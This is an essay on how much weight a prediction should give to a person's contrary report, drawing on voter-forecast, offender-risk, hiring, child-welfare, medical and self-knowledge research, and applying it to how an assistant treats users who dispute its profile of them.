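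| Real exceptions | 8% of ordinary cases bring a false claim | 1% do | 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of cases | 2% of claims genuine | 15% | 64% |
| 2% | 19% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 56% | 91% | 99% |
| 25% | 79% | 97% | over 99% |

The 8% column describes equally trustworthy people in every row. Of those who are exceptions, 90% say so, and 8% of the others wrongly claim to be exceptions, which gives a claim a likelihood ratio of about 11. Real exceptions are rarer when the formula is more accurate, so a claim then needs stronger evidence. When the formula is right 75% of the time, four in five such claims are true. When it is right 98% of the time, a claim needs a likelihood ratio above 49 to be more likely true than false, so most of these people's claims are false.

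Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone, meaning the frequencies of each condition. They also noticed, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, that their colleagues confused the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. The two probabilities can be very different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, senior citizens accounted for 57% of a year's deaths, but far fewer than 57% of senior citizens died that year. A designer makes the same mistake if she learns that 90% of exceptional users speak up and concludes that 90% of those who speak up are exceptional.

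A user's silence is also evidence that the prediction is right. In the example of 1,000 cases, about 904 bring no claim, and only two of those are real exceptions. If users can easily object, an assistant should therefore be slightly more confident in its prediction for those who don't, moving from 98% to 99.8% in this example. This only works if users have seen what the assistant is about to do. If a user doesn't know that her profile includes "prefers short answers", her failure to dispute it is not evidence that it is correct.

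A report of a broken leg can justify overruling the prediction because its false-report rate, $f$, is very low. People with sound legs hardly ever say they have just broken one. But people say "This time will be different" on many ordinary occasions, so that report belongs on the left of the table.

### What voters say and what they do

The percentages so far are invented, and few studies provide real ones to replace them. Such a study needs a prediction from each person's record, a contrary statement from the same person, and an outcome that someone else recorded, all of which are available for elections. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared 29,403 interviews from seven American surveys with public records of who voted. Five of the surveys preceded the 2008 presidential election. Interviewers asked people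 whether they were almost certain to vote, would probably vote, had a 50-50 chance of voting, or didn't think they would vote.

The formula here predicts whether each person would vote in 2008 from records of how many of the previous two general elections they had voted in, using the turnout of people with the same history. The group turnouts and likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the percentages and counts that Rogers and Aida published.

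| Votes in the previous two general elections | Turnout of the whole group in 2008 | Said they would not vote | Of these, voted anyway | Likelihood ratio of "I won't vote" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 92.6% of 6,831 | 70 | 75.7% | 4.0 |
| One | 78.0% of 2,349 | 59 | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Neither | 58.5% of 1,196 | 54 | 31.5% | 3.1 |

Three-quarters of the regular voters who said they wouldn't vote voted anyway. Their denials were still informative, because their turnout was 17 points below that of regular voters in general. But a likelihood ratio of 4 is too small to lower a prediction of 92.6% to 50%, which would take a ratio of about 12.5.

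Among people with no recent votes, a denial of about the same strength was enough to reverse the prediction. Their predicted turnout was 58.5%, so any ratio above 1.4 would have brought it below half, and only 31.5% of those who said no turned out. Someone hearing "I won't vote" would usually have been right to believe it from people with neither vote and to disbelieve it from people with both, although it was about equally good evidence in each case.

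These figures are based on few people. With 70 respondents, sampling error alone would allow a true turnout from about 65% to 84%, and so a ratio from about 2 to 7. The differences between 4.0, 3.0 and 3.1 are therefore too small to be meaningful. Recording errors also matter when an answer is this rare. Only 1% of regular voters said no, so if interviewers had recorded the wrong answer for one regular voter in 200, that could account for about 34 of the 70. A study of how often users contradict a good model, and how often they are right, would have the same problem.

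Fewer than 1% of the regular voters who voted had said they wouldn't. Such a denial was still weak evidence, because regular voters who did stay at home had so seldom said they would. Of about 504 who stayed at home, only 17, or 3%, had said so beforehand, whereas the invented example assumed 90%. About 390 had told the interviewer that they were almost certain to vote.

Rogers and Aida found in all three elections that people's predictions were least accurate when they predicted a departure from their own record. In 2008, 93.5% of regular voters who said they were almost certain to vote did vote, while 24.3% of those who said they would not vote didn't. The gap was much narrower among people who had voted in neither earlier election. In that group, 68.5% of those who said they would not vote were right, as were 64.8% of those who said they were almost certain to vote.

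Most of the inaccuracy in people's reports that they are about to change comes from the rarity of such changes, as with the false exceptions above, so it doesn't show that people know less about themselves at those times. If they did, a regular voter's statement that they wouldn't vote should have a lower likelihood ratio than the same statement from other people, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a 2009 survey of Black and Hispanic voters in New Jersey, the ratio was about 1.7 both for people with two recent votes and for people with none. In Wisconsin's 2011 recall elections, it was 2.1 for regular voters and 3.8 for people who had missed both of the comparable earlier elections. A promise to start voting was weak evidence for a different reason. In 2008, 72% of people with no recent votes said they were almost certain to vote, and an answer that common does little to separate those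 who will vote from those who won't, so its ratio was only 1.3.

Some regular voters who say they won't vote and then do may have been complaining about politics rather than predicting anything, and others may not have foreseen how friends and campaigns would draw them in. Rogers and Aida doubted that people said no to get off the phone, because turnout fell steadily from "almost certain" through "50-50" to "will not vote", with no uptick in the last group. Forecasts were also no more accurate near the election than months before it, so the problem wasn't that people answered too early. A likelihood ratio averages over all of these reasons, so a forecaster can use it without knowing which one applies. But the ratio depends on the setting in which it was measured. A user who interrupts her assistant to say it is wrong about her has different motives from someone answering a pollster, and there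 is no reason to expect her ratio to be 4.

### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio is correct only if the report adds information the model has not already used. Suppose a user's profile gives an 80% chance that she wants a short summary because she has usually asked for one, and she now says that she usually asks for short ones. She has told the assistant nothing new, so her remark has a ratio of 1. Legal scholars, following work by Lempert in 1977, also commonly use the ratio to measure the relevance of trial evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

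More often, a report only partly overlaps with the model's data. The earlier table of a hundred users shows how this can lead to a wrong prediction. If the ten desktop users who had asked for the long summary were the only people who asked, then 8 of the 20 people who used the long summary had asked for it (40%), and so had 2 of the 80 who used the short one (2.5%). The ratio of these rates is 16. Applying it to the overall 80% chance of using the short summary lowers that chance to 20%, which is the correct figure for those ten users.

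If the model already accounts for devices, it starts from 64% for anyone at a desktop. Applying the same ratio of 16 then gives 10%, half the correct figure, because only desktop users asked for the long summary. A request is therefore partly a sign that the user is at a desktop, which the model has already taken into account. Among desktop users alone, 8 of the 18 who used the long summary had asked for it, compared with 2 of the 32 who used the short one, a ratio of 7.1. Applying that ratio lowers 64% to the correct 20%.

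The correction is to compare like with like. If $x$ stands for everything the model has already used, the ratio to apply is

$$L = \frac{P(R \mid C, x)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C, x)}.$$

Voters' forecasts overlap with their records in this way. In the Wisconsin survey, "I will not vote" had a ratio of about 4.6 across all respondents, but only 2.1 among regular voters. The answer was partly a sign of a poor record, since people who had missed both comparable elections were five times as likely to say no as people who had voted in both. If a campaign starts from the regular voters' turnout of 90.4% and applies the ratio for the whole sample, it will expect 67% of the regular voters who say no to turn out. In fact, 82% of the 110 regular voters who said no turned out, the figure that the ratio of 2.1 gives.

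Regression models from the same study also show the overlap. In 2008, people's forecasts alone accounted for 4.0% of the variation in turnout, past voting alone for 10.8%, and the two together for 12.3%. (Every model also included age and gender.) Adding the forecast to the voting record thus explained another 1.5 points, well under half of the 4.0 points for the forecast alone. Rogers and Aida still recommend that pollsters combine the two.

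It is harder to establish whether people consult their own records before they make a forecast. Rogers and Aida analysed a Wisconsin experiment in which interviewers asked some respondents whether they had voted that April before asking about the coming election, and asked the others in the reverse order. About 80% recalled correctly, but the reminder made no difference to their forecasts. Among those asked about April first, 80.4% predicted their own turnout correctly, compared with 80.3% of the others. Either people already had their records in mind or they didn't use them even when reminded, and the results fit both explanations. An assistant that combines a forecast with a log needs to account for the measured overlap between them, whatever its cause.

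Counting repeated statements as separate evidence is a simpler case of the same error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the ratios of several pieces of evidence multiply when the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. If a user says three times that she won't go to the cinema, and each statement has a ratio of 4, treating them as independent gives a ratio of 64 and cuts a 90% prediction to 12%. Counting only the first statement cuts it to 69%. The right figure is probably nearer 69%, since whatever made her wrong the first time would usually make her wrong the third time too, although someone who insists may well be surer than someone who mentions it in passing. An email from the airline saying that she will be abroad that night can be counted separately, because it doesn't depend on her judgment.

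### A calibrated model can be wrong about the people who object

A company can't answer a user's objection by pointing out that its model is calibrated. Calibration holds on average across everyone who gets the same prediction, and by objecting, the user has distinguished herself from most of them.

A model that gave each of the regular voters of 2008 a 92.6% chance of voting would have been perfectly calibrated for the group. But its prediction would have been 17 points too high for the 70 who said they wouldn't vote, and slightly too low for those who said they were almost certain to vote, 93.5% of whom did. An overall calibration check could not have revealed the error for the 70, because they were only 1% of the group and their low turnout barely affected the average.

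The likelihood ratio and the subgroup's frequency give the same information. For the desktop users, the ratio of 7.1 led to the same 20% as a simple count of those who had asked for the long summary. This suggests an easier method than estimating how often people make a given remark. Wherever the company can record an outcome that is fair to both sides, it can collect the cases in which the model gave about 80% and the user said otherwise, and count how often the model was right. If the model was right in 60% of them, the assistant should use 60% for the next such user, without also multiplying by a likelihood ratio. The count already accounts for false claims, rarity and overlap with the model's data. Finding enough cases is difficult, since there were only 70 even among 6,831 regular voters.

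A subgroup of objectors can contain smaller groups that behave differently. The 2008 surveys recorded "will not vote" without a reason. Suppose that ten of the 70 regular voters were expecting surgery that week, or had some other reason that would keep anyone at home, and that none of the ten voted. The remaining 60 would then have turned out at 88%, only slightly below the rate for regular voters in general, and their denials would have had a ratio of only about 1.7. The average of 75.7% would have been far too high for those ten and too low for everybody else. An assistant can separate the two groups by asking the user why, which a pollster can't do with a question that offers only four fixed answers.

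## What happens when people may overrule the formula

People who see a formula's answer and may overrule it tend to do better than they would without it, but worse than the formula alone. In a study that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described in 1989, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A rule fitted to earlier cases got 83% of new cases right, while experienced clinicians with the same results got 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's answer, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%.

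The experienced clinicians finished eight points below the rule, so they must have made eight more mistaken overrides than justified ones in every hundred cases. The inexperienced clinicians must have made 15 more. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians who overrode the rule more sparingly might gain an advantage, but nobody had studied this adequately.

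The clinicians in that experiment had only the test results that the rule already used, so they could not find any broken-leg exceptions. People who assess offenders have a better chance of finding them, because they have usually met the offender and can learn things that no form covers.

### Raising and lowering offenders' risk levels

Many prison and probation services use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), or its youth version, the YLS/CMI, to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The youth version counts how many of 42 risk factors a young person has, and the total puts them at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Staff may then change the level if they know something the inventory doesn't cover. The LS/CMI's developers recommended doing this in no more than 10% of assessments.

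Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these levels by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Assigning levels at random gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how people are ranked, it measures discrimination but not calibration, which is how closely predicted reoffending rates match actual rates.

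Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, found that the LS/CMI ranked sexual offenders fairly well, with an AUC of .77 for any reoffending and .74 for violent and for sexual reoffending. When assessors adjusted the risk levels, they raised them much more often than they lowered them, and the adjusted levels predicted less accurately. Accuracy fell most for sexual offenders, whose risk the assessors raised too far, partly because of characteristics unrelated to risk. Only 3.7% of these offenders committed another sexual offence, so when an assessor raised someone's level for fear of one, it usually didn't happen.

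The AUC falls when assessors raise the wrong people, or when they put so many people in the top categories that the categories no longer separate them. Harshness alone would not lower it, because if assessors moved everyone up one step and the categories stayed distinct, the ranking would be the same.

Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, borrowed Meehl's example for a study of 3,646 people whom staff had assessed with the LS/CMI. Upward and downward overrides gave different results, and a single figure for all overrides can hide that difference. Both researchers also worked on *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023), which cites the 2018 study among the evidence that overrides reduce an inventory's predictive value.

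The 2023 study followed 597 young offenders in a metropolitan region of Québec for an average of four years. Youth workers changed the level in 200 cases, about a third. They raised it in 181 and lowered it in 19, nearly always by one step. In most earlier studies of young offenders, staff had changed between 7% and 14% of levels, although one group of researchers found a rate of 42%, and 74% for those who had committed sexual offences.

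In this sample, the youth workers overrode the inventory at more than three times the recommended maximum rate, with no measurable harm. The AUCs were generally slightly higher after the overrides, by .005 to .046, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 597 people, a real improvement of a few hundredths could easily go undetected, so the overrides may have improved accuracy a little. The gain was very small even though there was plenty of room for improvement, since the inventory's levels predicted reoffending less accurately here than in other places.

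The pattern of the overrides helps explain why. Youth workers were most likely to raise the level of young people who already scored high on criminal history, delinquent friends, personality and attitudes. The inventory had already counted all of these, so the workers were largely counting the same facts twice. Among youths with the same initial level, workers were also more likely to raise the level of those who were Black and to lower the level of those who were White. These racial differences were small, but they were unrelated to the kind of exceptional fact that justifies an override.

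A broken leg also explains a single case, whereas raising the level of 30% of a sample while lowering 3% implies that the inventory is generally too lenient. That may be true in this region, but it is a claim about calibration, so the youth centre could check it once against its own records and correct the inventory for everyone instead of making hundreds of separate judgments.

Some of the overrides may have been decisions about how to manage a person rather than predictions. A young person's level determined how often they met their youth worker, and a senior manager told Parent and colleagues that workers had used overrides to adjust the intensity of the intervention. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, reached a similar conclusion about 15,744 adult offenders in Québec. Staff seldom overrode the LS/CMI, and did so mainly in a few combinations of circumstances,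 apparently when the predicted risk didn't fit how they thought the person should be managed.

This makes the criminal-justice studies harder to interpret. If a worker raises a teenager's risk level to get him more support, and the support keeps him out of trouble, the override counts as an error in the study. The evidence that these overrides are poor forecasts is fairly consistent, but it can't show how many were bad decisions.

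### Managers and a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a larger study, used records from 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

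The researchers mainly measured success by how long a new worker stayed, because the firms paid for several weeks of training and half of the workers left within about 99 days. Among workers whose jobs had ended, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

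They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should hire better workers. Instead, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. There must have been plenty of yellows who would have outlasted a green, since the average differences were only 12 or 18 days, but the managers weren't good enough at picking them out.

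Managers might have been hiring more productive workers at the expense of how long they stayed, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised hourly output, which they had for about a quarter of the hires. A more serious weakness is that their data didn't include job offers. If a manager's green applicants all turned the job down and the manager hired a yellow one, the manager would seem to have overruled the test. Jobs that good applicants refuse may also be jobs that people leave quickly, which would produce the same correlation even if managers' judgment was sound. The researchers tried to limit this problem in their analysis, but they didn't randomly assign which managers had discretion.

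They inferred that managers often overrule the test out of bias or error, and not only because they have better information. Some exceptions may well have been good, but the bad ones outweighed them.

### Why people see too many broken legs

Bishop and Trout use the term "selective defection" for generally following a rule but departing from it whenever one thinks one knows better. In a news report, *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), Hoffman explained the managers' departures by saying that people are usually overconfident about what they can learn about an applicant.

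Research on interviews supports this. Admissions officers, employers and parole boards make worse predictions when they read a file and hold an unstructured interview than when they read the file alone. Bishop and Trout call this the interview effect. It is surprising, because interviewers could ignore anything unhelpful the candidate said. But an hour with a charming or nervous stranger is vivid, and it seems to distract them from duller facts that predict better, such as exam results.

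Knowing many details about an applicant also makes them seem unique. Every applicant has some feature that no other has, so a manager who looks for a reason to overrule the test will always find one. The sense that an applicant is unique therefore doesn't help the manager tell whether the test will be wrong about them.

Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their MMPI profiles, then built a linear formula for each psychologist that imitated their judgments as closely as possible. Bishop and Trout report that in 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. When psychologists departed from their usual way of weighing the scores, they were more likely to be making a mistake than catching an exception. The study shows that a judge's feeling that a profile calls for different treatment is mostly noise. The result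 doesn't apply to someone who has learned a new fact, because the psychologists saw only the profiles.

People also rarely find out when an override was wrong. A manager who hires a yellow applicant never sees how long the rejected green applicant would have stayed. A youth worker who raises someone's level to "high" can credit the extra supervision if he stays out of trouble, and can conclude that the higher level was right if he doesn't. Neither builds up a record of failed overrides, while a striking success is easy to remember. A worker who lowers a level may also have to answer for it if the young person then commits a violent offence, but hardly anyone will notice if a harmless teenager has too many appointments. This may be one reason why upward overrides were so much more common.

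### Call workers who noticed a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced the best evidence that people can recognise when a formula has gone wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the system marked an investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

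Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the system sometimes displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the correct scores and compare them with the workers' decisions. The workers didn't know about the fault, but their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones on their screens.

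The workers were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory mark were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the fault had taken more than 12 points off their score. The social workers who then visited the families mostly agreed. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others.

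Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They approved investigations for 66% of the cases marked mandatory, and still approved them for 57% of the cases marked that way only because of the fault. Below the highest range of scores, inflated scores made no clear difference to their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges that found nearly the reverse. When sentencing recommendations contained mistakes, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Which errors people catch may therefore depend on which they most want to avoid, as well as on what they know.

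De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny result as evidence against removing people from such decisions, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that people can improve on a formula that is working properly, because the workers mostly moved a broken score towards what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the records that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced, so workers hired later might not do as well.

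The call workers had a much better reason to disagree than the youth workers in Québec did. When a query replaced a family's history with zeros, the worker could see facts that the formula lacked, as in Meehl's example, though few of those facts were as decisive as a broken leg. The youth workers mostly reacted to facts that the inventory had already counted.

### Testing for information the formula lacks

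Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's can't settle whether the expert knows something that the formula doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show why with a simple model. Let the outcome be $Y = X + U$, where the algorithm has the recorded fact $X$ and only the expert can see $U$. The algorithm predicts $X$. The expert notices both facts but uses them crudely, paying attention only to whether each is positive or negative:

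$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U).$$

For example, suppose that $X$ is equally likely to be −5, −1, 1 or 5, and that $U$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The algorithm is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The expert is exactly right when $X$ is −1 or 1 but off by 4 when it is −5 or 5, so the expert's average squared error is 8. Although the expert is much less accurate, anyone who knows $X$ can subtract its sign from the expert's forecast, recover $U$, and predict $Y$ perfectly. The full model also adds random noise to the outcome and the forecast, so the prediction is no longer perfect, but the expert's forecast still improves it.

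The researchers therefore test a different claim, that the expert's forecast tells us nothing about the outcome once we know the recorded data:

$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

If this claim is true, two patients with identical records could exchange forecasts without making the forecasts any less accurate on average. The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
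2. Count the expert's errors on these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000, and find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the original. Where the numbers are equal, toss a coin to decide whether to include the version.

A small share means that the expert's forecasts fit the patients they were made for better than chance would explain, so the expert must have used something that isn't in the record.

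Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit, and a standard guide to that decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to come back within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

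| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors decided correctly less often than a rule that admits everyone with a score above 2, but they were clearly trying to avoid sending home anyone in danger. Out of 1,000 patients, they would miss about 4 who went on to have a bad outcome, while the rule would miss about 13. The doctors would also admit about 110 more patients who didn't need it. Whether the doctors did worse overall depends on how much a missed bleed matters compared with an unnecessary night in hospital.

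The swap test showed that the doctors also had information that the score lacked. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Most pairs were uninformative, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In the 44 pairs where the decisions and the outcomes both differed, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times. If they had been guessing, they would have been right about 22 times.

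Smaller samples show how much data such a test needs. With 100 pairs, only six were informative, and the doctors were right in five of them. That result was inconclusive because it could plausibly have come from guessing ($p$ = .061). With 250 pairs, the $p$-value fell to .003.

The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and a patient's electronic record may not mention it, but a doctor can ask. An algorithm that included the patient's answer might capture much of what the doctors added. The test shows only that no algorithm restricted to the same nine facts could do so.

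A weakness of this result, common in such studies, is that a decision can affect the outcome used to judge it. Patients had to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there, so admitting someone may itself have made a "bad outcome" more likely. Alur and colleagues think this problem was limited, because specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided on the procedures, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

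Staff in the offender studies may have had useful information even when their overrides lowered an inventory's accuracy. They may have known something about a few people but overreacted to it, or made other changes for other reasons that outweighed its benefit. A researcher could check by pairing offenders with identical inventory answers and seeing whether those whose level the staff raised reoffended more often. If they did, the inventory would need the information it was missing, even though the staff's overrides had made the predictions worse.

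### When the override comes from the person predicted

The professionals in these studies were all judging someone else, but a user who contradicts an assistant knows her own circumstances first-hand. In this respect she is more like the patient, who knows about the blood thinners, than the doctor.

That advantage applies only to information missing from the log. If she says "I always prefer detail", she may be summarising the same exchanges that the model has already counted, much as the youth workers counted a criminal record twice. If she looks at her profile and says "I don't live in Leeds any more", she is doing what the call workers did when they saw a score that didn't fit the family's records. Users have a better chance of catching that kind of error if the assistant shows them the facts behind a prediction as well as its conclusion.

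Some of the reasons why professionals find too many exceptions apply more strongly to users, and others less. A user's own case is the most vivid one to her, and she has no others to compare it with, so she may be even more inclined than a manager to think that the usual pattern doesn't apply. But stereotypes about other groups, which seem to have influenced some of the youth workers, are less likely to distort what she says about her own taste in summaries.

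A user's stake in the answer can make her report more or less reliable. If she insists on the long summary, she has to read it herself, so she has a reason not to insist carelessly, whereas a youth worker who raises a teenager's level doesn't have to attend the extra meetings. But she may want to be someone who reads long reports or goes to the gym every morning, and people's forecasts of their own behaviour have their own record of errors. She may also gain from a particular answer, such as one that lowers her insurance quote.

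Finally, she may be choosing what should happen rather than forecasting what will, like the youth workers who wanted more meetings. Suppose the assistant gives her the long summary, and the log records that she opened only the first page. She was wrong if she had predicted that she would read it all, but the log is no evidence of a mistake if she wanted the details on hand in case someone asked about them at the meeting.

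## How accurate people are about themselves

People usually judge how anxious they feel better than their friends do, but they are worse judges of how intelligent or creative they are. In *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to predict such differences. An assistant is in much the same position as the friends, because it sees what a user does but has to infer what she feels and wants.

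### Feelings, behaviour and abilities

Vazire's model predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. Other people should be more accurate about very desirable or undesirable traits, because it is easier to admit that a friend isn't brilliant than to admit it about oneself.

Vazire tested the model on 165 people, who rated themselves and were each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. To measure what they were like without relying on anyone's ratings, she had the volunteers complete several tasks. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), they took an IQ test, joined a group discussion with no leader, and gave a filmed two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders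 watched the films for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while the friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. The two groups were about equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness, which anyone can observe, although she had expected friends to do better. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes an earlier study in which acquaintances did predict people's assertive and talkative behaviour better than the people themselves did. The evidence that others know our visible behaviour better than we do is therefore mixed.

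Accuracy here means how well ratings distinguish high scorers from low scorers. Friends rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but those whom friends rated highest did score highest on the tests. People's ratings of their own intelligence and creativity bore little relation to their scores. This pattern includes users who underrate their own writing as well as those who overrate it, so an assistant can't correct such self-ratings by lowering them all.

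In one study, neither students nor people close to them were very accurate about the students' everyday behaviour. Vazire and Matthias Mehl had the students wear a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days, then compared the recordings with ratings by both groups. Across 20 kinds of behaviour, each set of ratings had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. The students were more accurate about how much they argued, but the people close to them were more accurate about how often they attended class. Four days is a short sample, which would lower the correlations. Still, if a user says "I usually read the whole document", an assistant with a year of reliable logs may well be more accurate than she is.

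Self-estimates of ability are about as weak. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) cites a synthesis of earlier research in which such estimates correlated .29 on average with measured performance. In the paper's own study of 448 Austrian pupils, 14-year-olds couldn't judge their own verbal intelligence, but their classmates could. Only the pupils could judge how well they managed their own emotions. Creativity didn't fit Vazire's pattern, because both the pupils and their classmates judged it with some accuracy.

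These studies mostly concern what people are like in general, whereas a user who contradicts an assistant is often talking about the present moment. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment* (2019), Jessie Sun and Vazire had 248 people wear a recorder for a week and report four times a day on how they were behaving. They compared these reports with the judgments of observers who listened to the recordings. Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks* reports that people could tell fairly well whether they were being outgoing or conscientious, but less well whether they were being rude. Wanting to look good seems to make even reports about the last few hours less accurate.

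None of this research measured how well people know what they like, because there is no equivalent of an IQ test for preferences. In her National Humanities Center essay, Vazire writes that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, but sometimes get them wrong. Her model gives some reason to agree. Other people can't easily see that someone wants a long summary, and hardly anyone would judge them for it. Claiming to love difficult novels is more flattering, so an assistant has more reason to compare that claim with what the user reads.

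### When people don't notice that they got the wrong thing

People's reports of what they currently like have a limit that Vazire's model doesn't cover. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In three of these rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

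Participants noticed only 13% of the switches when they happened. Counting people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to about 26%. Everyone else explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness. They later repeated the trick with shoppers choosing between two jams or two teas, who caught no more than a third of the switches.

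These experiments show that people often fail to check whether they received what they chose, and that they can give a fluent reason for either option. They don't show that the original choices were wrong. Someone who found two faces about equally attractive could easily have lost track of which one she picked, and participants had little to lose by getting the wrong photograph.

An assistant therefore has less reason to take a user's silence as approval. If a user asks for a formal letter, receives a casual one and doesn't complain, she may not have noticed. The log will still show that she accepted it, and a model trained on the log will use that as evidence of her taste. Her taste may also change to match the error. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had been given the face they hadn't chosen tended to prefer it when they chose between the same pair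 again.

Choice blindness also suggests that when a user says "I don't like this draft because it's too formal," an assistant should trust the dislike more than the explanation. Her dislike is good evidence that the draft needs changing, but her explanation may be a guess about the cause. Making the draft less formal is a sensible first attempt, and if she dislikes the new version too, the assistant should first doubt her explanation.

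### Why people say they chose something

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known argument against trusting people's explanations, which is that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

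Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices much as a stranger would, by asking themselves what usually leads someone to make that choice. They supported this with experiments in which onlookers, who had only a description of the situation, named much the same influences as the participants did. If they were right, a user's explanation of her choice may be true, but it often tells an assistant only what it could have guessed.

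Smith and Miller (1978) disputed both Nisbett and Wilson's evidence and their conclusion in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They pointed out that many of the experiments compared groups who had received different treatment, so a participant who saw only one version of a situation could hardly report how she would have reacted to the other. They also complained that the theory was nearly impossible to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute a participant's correct explanation to a lucky guess.

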